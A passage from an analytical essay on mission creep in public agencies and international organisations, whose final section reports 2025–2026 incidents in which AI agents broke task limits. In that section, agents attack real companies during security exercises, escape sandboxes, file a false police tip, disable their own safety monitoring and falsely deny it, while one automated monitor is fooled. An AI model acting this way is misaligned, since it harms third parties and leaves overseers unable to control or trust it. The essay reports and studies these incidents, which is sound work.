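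The theory can explain that denial, since lockdowns and mandates interfered with individual rights. But national governments had imposed them, and the WHO had never claimed the power to do so. If people can hold an organization responsible for other bodies' measures, its own conduct in an emergency does not reliably predict whether it will keep its powers.

The American withdrawal is harder for the theory to explain. Donald Trump ordered it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. He accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and of failing to show independence from its members' political influence, which is mostly a complaint that it had been too weak. In July 2025 his administration also rejected the 2024 amendments, this time citing national sovereignty.

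The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, but its emergency powers over the remaining members did not change. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory is about arguments among members who intend to stay, but a rich member can do a good deal of damage by leaving, without winning the argument. The power of individual states seems to matter more here than in his Security Council cases.

### From evictions to infections

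In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally supported rental homes for 120 days, then let the ban lapse in July. On 8 August, Trump (2020) complained in *Executive Order 13945* of "the failure of the Congress to act" and told the health secretary and the CDC's director to consider whether halting evictions was reasonably necessary to stop the virus spreading between states. The CDC's own ban took effect on 4 September, and the White House (2020) presented it as a consequence of the president's order.

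The CDC relied on Section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. It allows federal health officials to make regulations they judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states. A second sentence gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, then adds "other measures". Officials had mostly used the law to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, including small turtles.

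The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) connected evictions to infection in these steps:

1. Tenants who lose their homes have to move, often into shared housing or shelters. In a Census Bureau survey, 32 percent of renters said they would move in with friends or family.
2. The virus spreads easily in such places. One study estimated that people who live with an infected person are six times as likely to catch it as that person's other close contacts.
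3. Some of those who move will cross state lines.
4. Halting evictions is therefore a way to prevent the spread of disease between states.

The connection between evictions and interstate infection is thin, even though each step in the argument is reasonable, as in the argument that made nearly every American phone record "relevant" to terrorism. Suppose one evicted household in ten moves to another state, and one in a hundred of those carries the virus. Then only one eviction in a thousand takes the virus directly across a state line. The CDC could correctly answer that a single infected household may start a long chain of cases, but the same is true of almost anything that makes people travel.

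The order covered tenants throughout the country who had lost income and had nowhere else to go. They still owed their rent. Landlords who evicted them risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

### Who asked for the renewals

The ban changed hands several times:

| Period | Who imposed or extended the ban |
|---|---|
| March to July 2020 | Congress, for homes with federal support |
| September to December 2020 | CDC, after Trump's order |
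| January 2021 | Congress, by extending the CDC's ban |
| February to July 2021 | CDC, in three renewals that President Joe Biden supported |
| August 2021 | CDC, at Biden's request |

At the end of June 2021, the Supreme Court let the ban run until its expiry date. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he was willing to wait because the ban had only a few weeks left. The CDC had described this extension as the last.

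Then the more contagious Delta variant spread, and Democratic leaders in Congress pressed Biden to act. On Sunday, 1 August, the White House asked the CDC to look for a legal way to continue the eviction ban. At the next day's briefing (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021), Biden's adviser Gene Sperling said the CDC had found no authority even for a ban limited to counties with many cases. He added that Biden wanted his staff to push back where agencies had taken a narrow view of their powers. On Tuesday the CDC imposed a ban limited to such counties.

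Reporters asked what had changed. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, August 4, 2021* (2021), lawyers at the CDC and in the White House Counsel's Office had approved the order. Psaki stressed that it was narrower than the old one and that the Delta variant had made matters worse. The narrower scope cannot explain the change of mind, since the CDC had considered that option on Monday and found no authority for it. The order also did not stay narrow, because by late August more than 90 percent of counties had enough cases to be covered.

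On 26 August the Supreme Court ended the ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), with three justices dissenting. The Court held that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its authority, and that a federal eviction ban could continue only if Congress specifically authorized it, which Congress did not do.

### Avoiding blame or doing a duty

During the pandemic, critics often said that health agencies acted out of fear of blame. A drug regulator gets more publicity for approving a harmful medicine than for delaying a good one, even when patients die waiting, so its officials prefer delay. But an agency that cared only about blame should want the smallest possible mandate, because nobody can hold it responsible for things it doesn't control. Such a CDC would not have halted evictions, and would have said that housing was another agency's responsibility.

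A more plausible version is that an agency that fears blame may take over whatever affects its own problem, and return it once the new task brings more blame than it prevents. The agency must still be responsible for at least one problem, or nobody has a reason to keep the agency. The CDC is responsible for outbreaks, and people will blame it for deaths from disease even if the causes lie elsewhere. If crowded housing adds to those deaths, the CDC benefits from controlling evictions, while landlords and economic officials bear most of the burden.

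This version explains growth as well as restraint, but it can fit almost any outcome unless we know beforehand which failure people will punish more. The WHO's record offers some help in predicting that. Critics accused it of overreacting to influenza in 2009, and in 2014 it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. Like the UN's peacekeeping officials in Rwanda after Somalia, the WHO's officials may have been trying not to repeat their last mistake. They had other reasons to delay, including concern for the affected countries' economies.

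Fear of blame is a weaker explanation of the WHO's response to SARS. The WHO could have cited its old regulations as an excuse for doing nothing until China reported the outbreak, and acting was bound to anger several governments. Fear of blame also poorly explains the CDC's role in the eviction ban. Two presidents had to ask the CDC for the ban, and in August 2021 the agency initially answered that it lacked the power. The explanation works better for the politicians. Trump could contrast himself with an idle Congress, and members of Congress could demand that Biden extend a ban for which they had passed no law.

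The main alternative explanation is that staff sincerely believed they had a duty to protect health. This best explains the WHO's warnings during SARS, since most epidemiologists would have advised people to stay away from an outbreak. It also fits the timing of the CDC's last order. In its *Response in Opposition* (2021), the government told the Supreme Court that daily cases had risen almost tenfold since June, when the CDC was planning to let the eviction ban lapse.

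A duty to protect health has no obvious limit. The Supreme Court asked whether the CDC's reading of the law would also let it require free grocery deliveries for the sick, or free high-speed internet so that people could work from home. The CDC ordered neither, although both would probably have prevented some infections. Of the many measures that its duty might have supported, it adopted the one that two presidents wanted, a moratorium on evictions.

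### How the emergency measures ended

Both agencies could expand their roles very quickly. The WHO issued its first travel warnings over SARS about three weeks after its first global alert on the disease. The CDC took less than four weeks to produce its eviction ban in 2020, and a single day to find the authority for another in 2021.

The WHO lifted its SARS warnings as each place met its conditions. It ended the influenza emergency after nearly sixteen months and the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, after more than three years. This is an unusually good record of ending measures, but the WHO gave up little by ending them because it kept the powers behind them. After 2005 only the member states could take those powers away, and the Director-General could declare another emergency whenever a new threat appeared.

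The CDC's eviction ban was extended at every expiry date until July 2021, even though having to make a fresh decision each time should have made it easier to end. The expiry date also protected the ban in court. Justice Kavanaugh voted in June to leave it in place because it was about to end, but the CDC reinstated it three days after it expired.

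## Agencies that refused tasks, shrank or closed

The FBI's covert programmes and the CDC's eviction ban drew scrutiny from judges, journalists and historians because both agencies had gone well beyond their usual work. A list of well-known cases would therefore include a lot of mission creep even if most agencies kept to their mandates.

### Why famous cases cannot show how common creep is

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose Ana thinks 70 percent of organizations whose staff mostly follow rules eventually expand beyond their mandates, and Ben thinks only 20 percent do. A friend then describes five such organizations, all of which expanded.

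If the friend drew the five agencies at random, the evidence favours Ana by about 525 to 1, because the probability that all five expanded is 0.7⁵ on her view and 0.2⁵ on Ben's. But if the friend chose them because they had expanded, that probability is 1 on both views, and the evidence favours neither.

Now suppose the friend draws ten organizations at random and finds that four expanded. If *p* is the share of all such organizations that expand, the probability of this result is

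210 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four organizations out of ten.

| Evidence | Probability if 70% expand | Probability if 20% expand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen because they expanded | 100% | 100% | Favours neither |
| Four expansions in a random ten | 3.7% | 8.8% | Favours Ben, 2.4 to 1 |
| Five expansions in a random ten | 10.3% | 2.6% | Favours Ana, 3.9 to 1 |

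Four expansions in ten is closer to Ben's figure than to Ana's, but the evidence for him is weak. One more expansion would reverse the result, so it could depend on how a single borderline case is classified.

### Wilson on autonomy

James Q. Wilson, who advised the FBI in the 1970s, denied that agencies naturally want to grow. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes his 1978 book *The Investigators*, in which he argued that public executives mainly want autonomy, not "large budgets, new powers, or additional employees". He used "autonomy" to mean an agency's ability to act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it. An agency gains autonomy by earning so much goodwill and prestige that critics harm their own interests by attacking it.

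Niskanen's budget maximizer would accept any task that brought enough money. An executive who wants autonomy may refuse even well-funded work if it might cause a scandal, start a fight with a rival agency or attract new overseers.

Wilson thought that people in an agency want different things. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) explains the three levels he described in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Operators do the basic work and define the agency's culture by how they do it, managers shield them from political turbulence, and executives protect the agency's turf and autonomy. In a review of *Bureaucracy*, the blogger davekasten notes that Wilson explicitly rejected the assumption that agencies consistently maximize a shared utility function.

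### Hoover and narcotics

J. Edgar Hoover's reluctance to take on narcotics work is the best-known example of an agency head declining a task. Drug sales seldom have a victim who will call the police, since both parties want the sale, so narcotics agents relied heavily on posing as buyers. According to a 1980 article by Wilson, reprinted in the House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Undercover Guidelines* (1981), Hoover resisted any technique that might tempt agents to take bribes or expose them to bad publicity, because he considered public confidence in them the Bureau's main investigative resource. Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators* mentions the same wish to keep agents from temptation in explaining why the FBI long preferred gangster cases to white-collar and syndicate crime.

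Wilson also thought it inconceivable that Hoover would have investigated members of Congress in order to prosecute them. Hoover believed he would have more power if he left them alone, and Wilson agreed.

Hoover made the Bureau smaller in his first years as director. According to Crime Library's *The Life and Career of J. Edgar Hoover*, he cut the number of agents from 441 in 1924 to 339 in 1929 and returned $300,000 of a $2.4 million appropriation. He was cleaning up a corrupt agency, and a reputation for thrift and honesty was worth more to him than the money. But by the time he died in 1972, the Bureau had 8,566 agents, according to a broadcast transcript in the CIA's files, more than nineteen times as many as in 1924.

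Hoover's refusals therefore did not stop the Bureau from growing enormously, and the prestige he protected by refusing risky work probably helped him obtain larger budgets. Nor did they prevent mission creep. Domestic intelligence work seemed safer for the Bureau than narcotics work because presidents wanted it and the public knew little about it. Wilson's theory can explain why Hoover avoided narcotics and expanded domestic intelligence. Like the theory that agencies act from fear of blame, it can fit almost any decision in retrospect, but the danger of bribery in narcotics work was obvious beforehand.

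The FBI became less reluctant after Hoover's death, but it was still careful about the terms. An internal FBI memorandum (1981) summarizes a 238-page study from 1977 on whether the Bureau should take over the work of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The study concluded that drug enforcement would benefit if the FBI did only criminal investigation, leaving the regulation of commercial drugs to another agency. The FBI would also have to keep its own management and procedures, and the DEA would have to absorb all the losses and reductions. The study also raised the possibility that some DEA staff were corrupt. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director, told the Attorney General that there were other options, including no merger at all.

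The two agencies tried working together in New York, where a joint task force started in September 1977 with nine FBI agents, six DEA agents and a supervisor from each agency. According to an FBI memorandum, the DEA promoted its agents based on numbers of arrests and quantities of drugs, which made them impatient with long investigations. The memorandum's conclusion was that the results did not justify the effort.

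On 21 January 1982, the Attorney General gave the FBI jurisdiction over federal drug crimes alongside the DEA, whose head would report through the FBI's director, according to the Office of Justice Programs. The DEA (2021) says the purpose was to add staff and resources to the campaign against drugs. Hoover's personal standing had allowed him to keep drug work out of the FBI for decades, but it no longer constrained the Attorney General ten years after Hoover's death.

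### A regulator whose leaders supported its abolition

Congress began regulating airlines in 1938, partly because it feared that rich railroads would smother a young industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled which routes the airlines could fly and what they could charge. By the 1970s air travel was a giant industry and no longer needed this protection.

FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998) is a first-hand account by a former Acting Secretary of Transportation who campaigned for the change. He recalls that in forty years no new company had joined the 16 "trunk" airlines that provided scheduled national and international service. When World Airways applied in 1967 to fly cheaply between New York and Los Angeles, the Board studied the application for six and a half years, then dismissed it because the record was "stale". The trunk airlines' planes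 were 53 percent full in the 1975 financial year. Southwest flew only within Texas, so the Board did not regulate it, and it made money while charging half as much as its competitors.

Pressure for change first came from outside the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), when the Ford administration and Senator Edward Kennedy took up deregulation in early 1975. In April 1976, under chairman John Robson, the CAB became the first regulatory body to support deregulation, according to WordDisk's *Civil Aeronautics Board*. President Jimmy Carter then made Alfred Kahn, an economist who had specialized in deregulation, chairman.

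Opponents of a new law argued that Congress could leave the matter to Robson and Kahn, who were already willing to relax the rules. The FindLaw account describes this argument as a diversion, because the statute, court precedents and the Board's own bureaucracy limited what a chairman could do. A later chairman could also have tightened the rules again.

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board lost its powers in stages until it closed at the end of 1984 (Library of Congress, 2022). The day after signing, Carter (1978) told the Board's members and staff that they and he had "strongly supported" the law, in *Civil Aeronautics Board Letter on the Resignation of Alfred E. Kahn*. The Cato Institute's *Deregulating the Airlines*, a 1985 book review, treats the closure as an exception to the rule that "the bureaucracy goes on forever".

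The case refutes the idea that agency leaders always defend their agencies, but it is weaker evidence about career officials. Robson and Kahn were political appointees with good prospects elsewhere, and Kahn was leaving to become Carter's adviser on inflation. Carter had picked a chairman who already doubted the value of the Board's work. A principal that wants to shrink an agency can achieve much of that by appointing a leader who agrees, though closing the Board still took an act of Congress.

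Congress abolished the CAB but kept some of its functions. The Department of Transportation took over the remaining duties, including those concerning international routes and air service to small towns.

### A charity that succeeded

The American polio charity now called the March of Dimes lost its original purpose because it helped bring polio under control. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved safe and effective in 1955. American polio cases fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

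The sociologist David Sills studied volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in *The Volunteers* (1957), just as the polio vaccine was coming into use. He found that many of them valued the foundation for more than its fight against polio, and he expected it to find a new goal instead of dissolving. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and, for a time, arthritis, and it later made premature birth a central concern.

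Sills called this process goal succession. It resembles mission creep in that the organization's abilities outlasted the problem they were built to address. The foundation's local chapters, experienced fundraisers and famous name were as useful against birth defects as against polio. But the foundation changed its purpose openly, and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. Its new work also did a great deal of good, so closing down after the vaccine would not obviously have been better.

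Several differences may explain why the foundation found a new cause and the CAB did not. The foundation's trustees could choose its purpose themselves, whereas the CAB needed Congress to give it another job. The foundation also had many neglected diseases to choose from. Other agencies already did the jobs closest to the CAB's, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulating air safety and another body investigating crashes. The foundation's volunteers were also attached to it, while many of the CAB's customers were angry about fares. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

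### An investigator that does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over the investigation of air crashes from the CAB in 1967. It establishes the probable cause of serious accidents in the air, on railways, on roads, at sea and in pipelines, and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot order anyone to follow its advice. In 1974 Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticize the department's regulators freely.

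The NTSB has good safety arguments for more power, since regulators have sometimes taken years to act on its recommendations or have rejected them. Yet nearly sixty years after its creation, it does not write safety rules. Wilson's theory suggests that its leaders might accept this because a board that wrote the rules would sometimes have to investigate its own mistakes, and would lose much of the reputation for independence that makes people listen to it. A simpler explanation is that Congress gave rule-making to other agencies and has seen no reason to move it.

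The NTSB's remit has still grown. In 1996, after relatives of crash victims complained about how airlines had treated them, Congress told the NTSB to coordinate help for families after major air disasters. Congress extended this duty to passenger rail accidents in 2008. In 2022 the NTSB and the FAA agreed on how to divide investigations of commercial space accidents. The NTSB has also campaigned for broad changes in the law. In 2013 it urged states to lower the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 percent, and Utah later did so.

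It is hard to say whether this is mission creep. Looking after families is a new task, but Congress assigned it. A general campaign on drunk driving goes further than explaining why two particular cars collided, but making recommendations is part of the NTSB's mandate. A strict count would include the NTSB among the agencies that expanded, while a count limited to agencies that acquired new powers over other people would not. In a sample as small as Ana and Ben's, the choice of definition could change the answer.

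### How often agencies die

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) was the first well-known attempt to measure how many government organizations survive. Kaufman identified 175 organizations that existed within US government departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or about 85 percent, still existed in 1973. On average, about one in 300 disappeared each year.

David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different result. He found that 62 percent of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period. Using a statistical model of survival times, he also found that an agency's risk of ending in a given year rose when political opponents of the people who had created it came to power.

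Much of the difference probably comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he could not count an organization that Congress created in 1935 and closed in 1946. His 1923 group also included many bodies that had already survived their early years, when agencies are most likely to close. Lewis followed each agency from its creation and therefore counted those that closed early. Kaufman's data help show how long the parts of an established department last, but they make agencies in general look much safer than they are.

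International organizations also die fairly often. *Death of International Organizations* (Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer existed. New organizations and those with few members were especially vulnerable. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Julia Gray, 2018) classed about 52 percent of the international economic organizations it studied as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which continue to operate but make little progress on their mandates.

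These studies are evidence against the belief that public organizations almost never close. They provide much less evidence about whether agencies take on new tasks, because an agency may survive for a century without adding one, or expand every year and then close after an election. A merger can also formally end an agency while its staff continue the same work elsewhere.

### Hiring at 234 international organizations

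Liu, whose interviews with officials shed light on the IMF's growth, has also measured scope directly, by looking at whom organizations try to hire. The data set in the February 2026 paper contains 630,500 job postings from 234 international organizations between 2007 and 2024. Departments write these postings to attract qualified candidates, so they have less reason to exaggerate than when they write reports for governments. The measure works as follows:

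1. Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand into 27 categories, including health, trade, climate and artificial intelligence. A posting could belong to several.
2. A language model trained on these examples classified the rest. It was about 95 percent accurate on postings held back for testing.
3. Each posting's weight was divided equally among its subjects, so a job in agriculture, development and trade counted as one third of each.
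4. The average over all of an organization's postings gave the share of its new work in each subject.

Agencies normally do some work outside their core mandate. Even at the fairly specialized International Atomic Energy Agency, only about 60 percent of the advertised work concerns energy. The rest includes work on health, the environment and agriculture, such as using nuclear techniques to develop new seeds.

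Liu then asked what organizations do when a new problem suddenly becomes prominent. The two main tests use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement in 2015, and they exclude organizations that already specialized in the subject. For each organization, Liu treated the member with the largest economy as the leading one and checked whether that member mentioned the subject more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. The comparison group consisted of organizations with mandates very remote from the subject, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources in the AI test. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the other organizations' change removes trends that affected them all.

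A separate test compared organizations led by the United States with those led by other countries after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Climate change was still a prominent problem then, but it mattered less to the incoming government.

| Test | Organizations | Estimated change in focus |
|---|---|---|
| AI, after ChatGPT | Leading member raised its priority | Up 23.7 percentage points |
| AI, after ChatGPT | Leading member did not | No clear change |
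| Climate, 2015 | Leading member raised its priority | Up 27.5 percent |
| Climate, 2015 | Leading member did not | No clear change |
| Climate, after the 2016 election | US-led development bodies | Down 26.1 percentage points |
| Climate, after the 2016 election | All US-led bodies | Down 8.6 percentage points, not statistically significant |

If these results are right, mission creep depends heavily on what the most powerful member wants, and it can reverse within a year. Much of the new work also replaced older work, since staff numbers at the UN's organizations grew by only about 3 percent a year on average.

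The sizes of the effects are harder to believe than their direction. Across all 234 organizations, AI made up well under 1 percent of advertised work even at the end of the period. Liu had so few AI jobs that the test combined them with telecommunications jobs, which must account for nearly all of the 23.7 points. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a large rise or a large fall in organizations whose leading member did not raise its priority on climate. Finding no clear change in that group is therefore weak evidence that those organizations stayed within their mandates, and Liu's claim that organizations expand *only* when the leading member cares depends on that finding.

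A further problem is that the AI test, unlike the climate tests, needed exceptions made by hand. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu classed them as countries that had not raised it as a priority for global cooperation. The reasons are plausible: the United States preferred domestic and industry-led regulation, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to developing countries. But the United States leads many organizations, so moving it to the other group could change the result a good deal.

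Liu also tested whether governments had paid for the expansion through earmarked contributions, which are restricted to a particular purpose. If they had, the earmarked climate money should have arrived before the climate jobs. Liu matched the job postings to 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which covered 90 of the organizations, and found no sign that more climate money led to more climate work one, two or three years later. Direct payment is therefore an unlikely explanation, but governments have other ways to make their wishes known, so the result does not prove that officials acted unprompted.

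In one case from Liu's interviews, an expansion that staff wanted made little progress. According to a former senior official, staff and many member states of the Caribbean Development Bank were interested in more projects with private companies. Canada was not, and the idea had great difficulty getting onto the agenda. Canada did care about gender equality, and the bank did more and more work on that.

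## AI agents that exceeded limited instructions in 2025 and 2026

Liu had to infer what international organizations do from the jobs they advertise. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser, and people who study one can usually read a log of everything it did, and often its written reasoning too. Today's agents are far from being guardians, but their developers train them to follow written norms, including norms about the limits of a task. In 2026, two leading developers published cases in which agents broke those limits.

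### What developers tell their models about limits

Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorized it to do. It should not seek power in unauthorized ways. If Claude meets an obstacle during a long task, such as a refused permission, it should distrust any reasoning that would conveniently let it finish, especially the conclusion that the situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. Anthropic would much prefer Claude to report that it cannot do the task as specified.

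The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, allow a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and rule out accumulating computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself. For highly autonomous work, the user and the model should agree on a scope that covers permitted sub-goals, acceptable side effects and the points at which the model must stop and ask.

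Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

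Microsoft's rule ranks above the task, so a more important task cannot outweigh it, unlike the 5-point penalty in the earlier pandemic guardian example, which a greater danger could outweigh. Whether training can produce a model that obeys such a rule is a separate question. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet trained any model on it.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its testing and daily work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that a site had restricted or charged for, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

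The tasks in the cases that Anthropic described in detail included web searches, scientific analysis and data collection, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). None of these tasks called for an attack. Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But it says it cannot rely on clear instructions alone, because people give agents vague tasks every day.

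Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The article also describes the best-known case. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, it filled out a form to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

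Persistence explains this case less well than the others. Nothing in the published account suggests that the model worked around an obstacle. Its instructions practically encouraged it to fill out forms on strangers' websites, and they evidently did not stop it from filling out one where a false entry could mislead a murder investigation. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to, because people follow many unwritten norms at work.

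### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four incidents it had described earlier in the year. All four took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. The models attacked real organizations in runs that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

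Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then reached a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In July Anthropic thought the models had simply mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, but by September it had largely changed its mind.

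By then it had read the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, examined their internal activity and run resampling experiments. In resampling, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the log, change the evidence in front of it, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic studied three of the incidents closely, with these results:

| Model | How it regarded the real systems | What happened in the reruns |
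|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | As a simulation | It continued until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | As a full replica of the internet | It had stopped in the actual incident, but mostly kept attacking |
| Opus 4.7 | As real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed it had no authorization |

Separate copies of Mythos 5 that looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding log, were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness. One of Anthropic's automated monitors also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident as a result.

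In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its exercise. A rule that a model should fail a task rather than break a limit is of little use if the model cannot end the task.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The largest took place in July, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

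Two later cases look more like misread instructions. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A misunderstanding could explain the weakened monitoring better than the denial, although models sometimes give wrong accounts of their own actions for no apparent reason.

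### How often agents break their limits

Published incidents, like famous cases of mission creep, are a biased sample, because developers report them when something has gone wrong. To look for further break-ins, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests that the worst cases are rare, but in a great many of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

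Models exceed their instructions much more often in tests that give them the opportunity. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution was outside the stated scope. In the replicated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so 30 percent may overstate how often they would do the same to a real company.

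Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment with gaps that a model could use, and released the results in November 2026. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures measure how often a model takes an opening that it should leave alone, not how often it would get out of a sound sandbox.

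Part of the improvement might come from models being more careful when they think they are being watched. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The newer models may have learned to respect limits in general, or only when somebody seems to be checking, and it is hard to tell which from a sandbox test.

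Monitoring of actual use avoids some of this difficulty. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of less than 0.01 percent of completions for getting around restrictions. A completion is a single response by the model, and a long task can require a thousand of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and each completion carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one breach in such a task would be

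1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

The true figure is probably lower, because 0.01 percent is an upper limit and breaches are likely to cluster in a few difficult tasks. But a guardian would work continuously for years, so even a tiny rate per response could lead to regular violations.

### Overstepping within a task and acquiring new ones

An agent can exceed its instructions in two ways. It may use forbidden means to finish the job it has, like a plumber who climbs over a neighbour's fence to reach a pipe. Or it may take on more jobs, and the powers to do them, until after several months it is doing work that nobody gave it at the start. Only the second is mission creep as the term applies to agencies. A break-in that ends with the exercise can do serious harm, but it doesn't expand the agent's mandate.

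Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns agents that used forbidden means to carry out assigned tasks. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop. The longest run lasted less than a day and a half, too short to show whether an agent's role would grow over months.

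A few of OpenAI's cases come closer to showing overstepping that accumulates. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and change the settings of evaluations. One agent's unauthorized access thus became the starting point for another's. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring also made a change that could have outlasted their task, because the next agent would have had more freedom if nobody had noticed. Repeated overstepping could add up to mission creep in this way, but these cases do not show that it did.

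Researchers studying longer tasks have mostly tested whether agents forget or abandon their goals, which is different from adding tasks to them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave each agent an explicit goal and then exposed it to competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but all the models drifted to some extent. These models are now old, but the experiment suggests that an agent's behaviour can change over a long job without anyone deciding to change it.

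To test for mission creep directly, researchers would have to give an agent a narrow job for several months, with plenty of related work available, and compare its tasks, tools and permissions at the start and the end. They would also need to record who proposed each addition, because people will give a useful agent more to do, and an agent has not broken any rule if its users keep extending its permissions.

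### Persistence, unclear instructions or a goal

Anthropic's evidence for learned persistence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some of these tasks contain mistakes. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, or accepts a cheat as a solution, only a model that ignores the limits gets the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the effect of such mistakes:

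1. Researchers collected 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated.
2. They trained a model of the Opus class on them.
3. They put the trained model into simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the incidents of that summer.
4. They ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training, and on several publicly available models.

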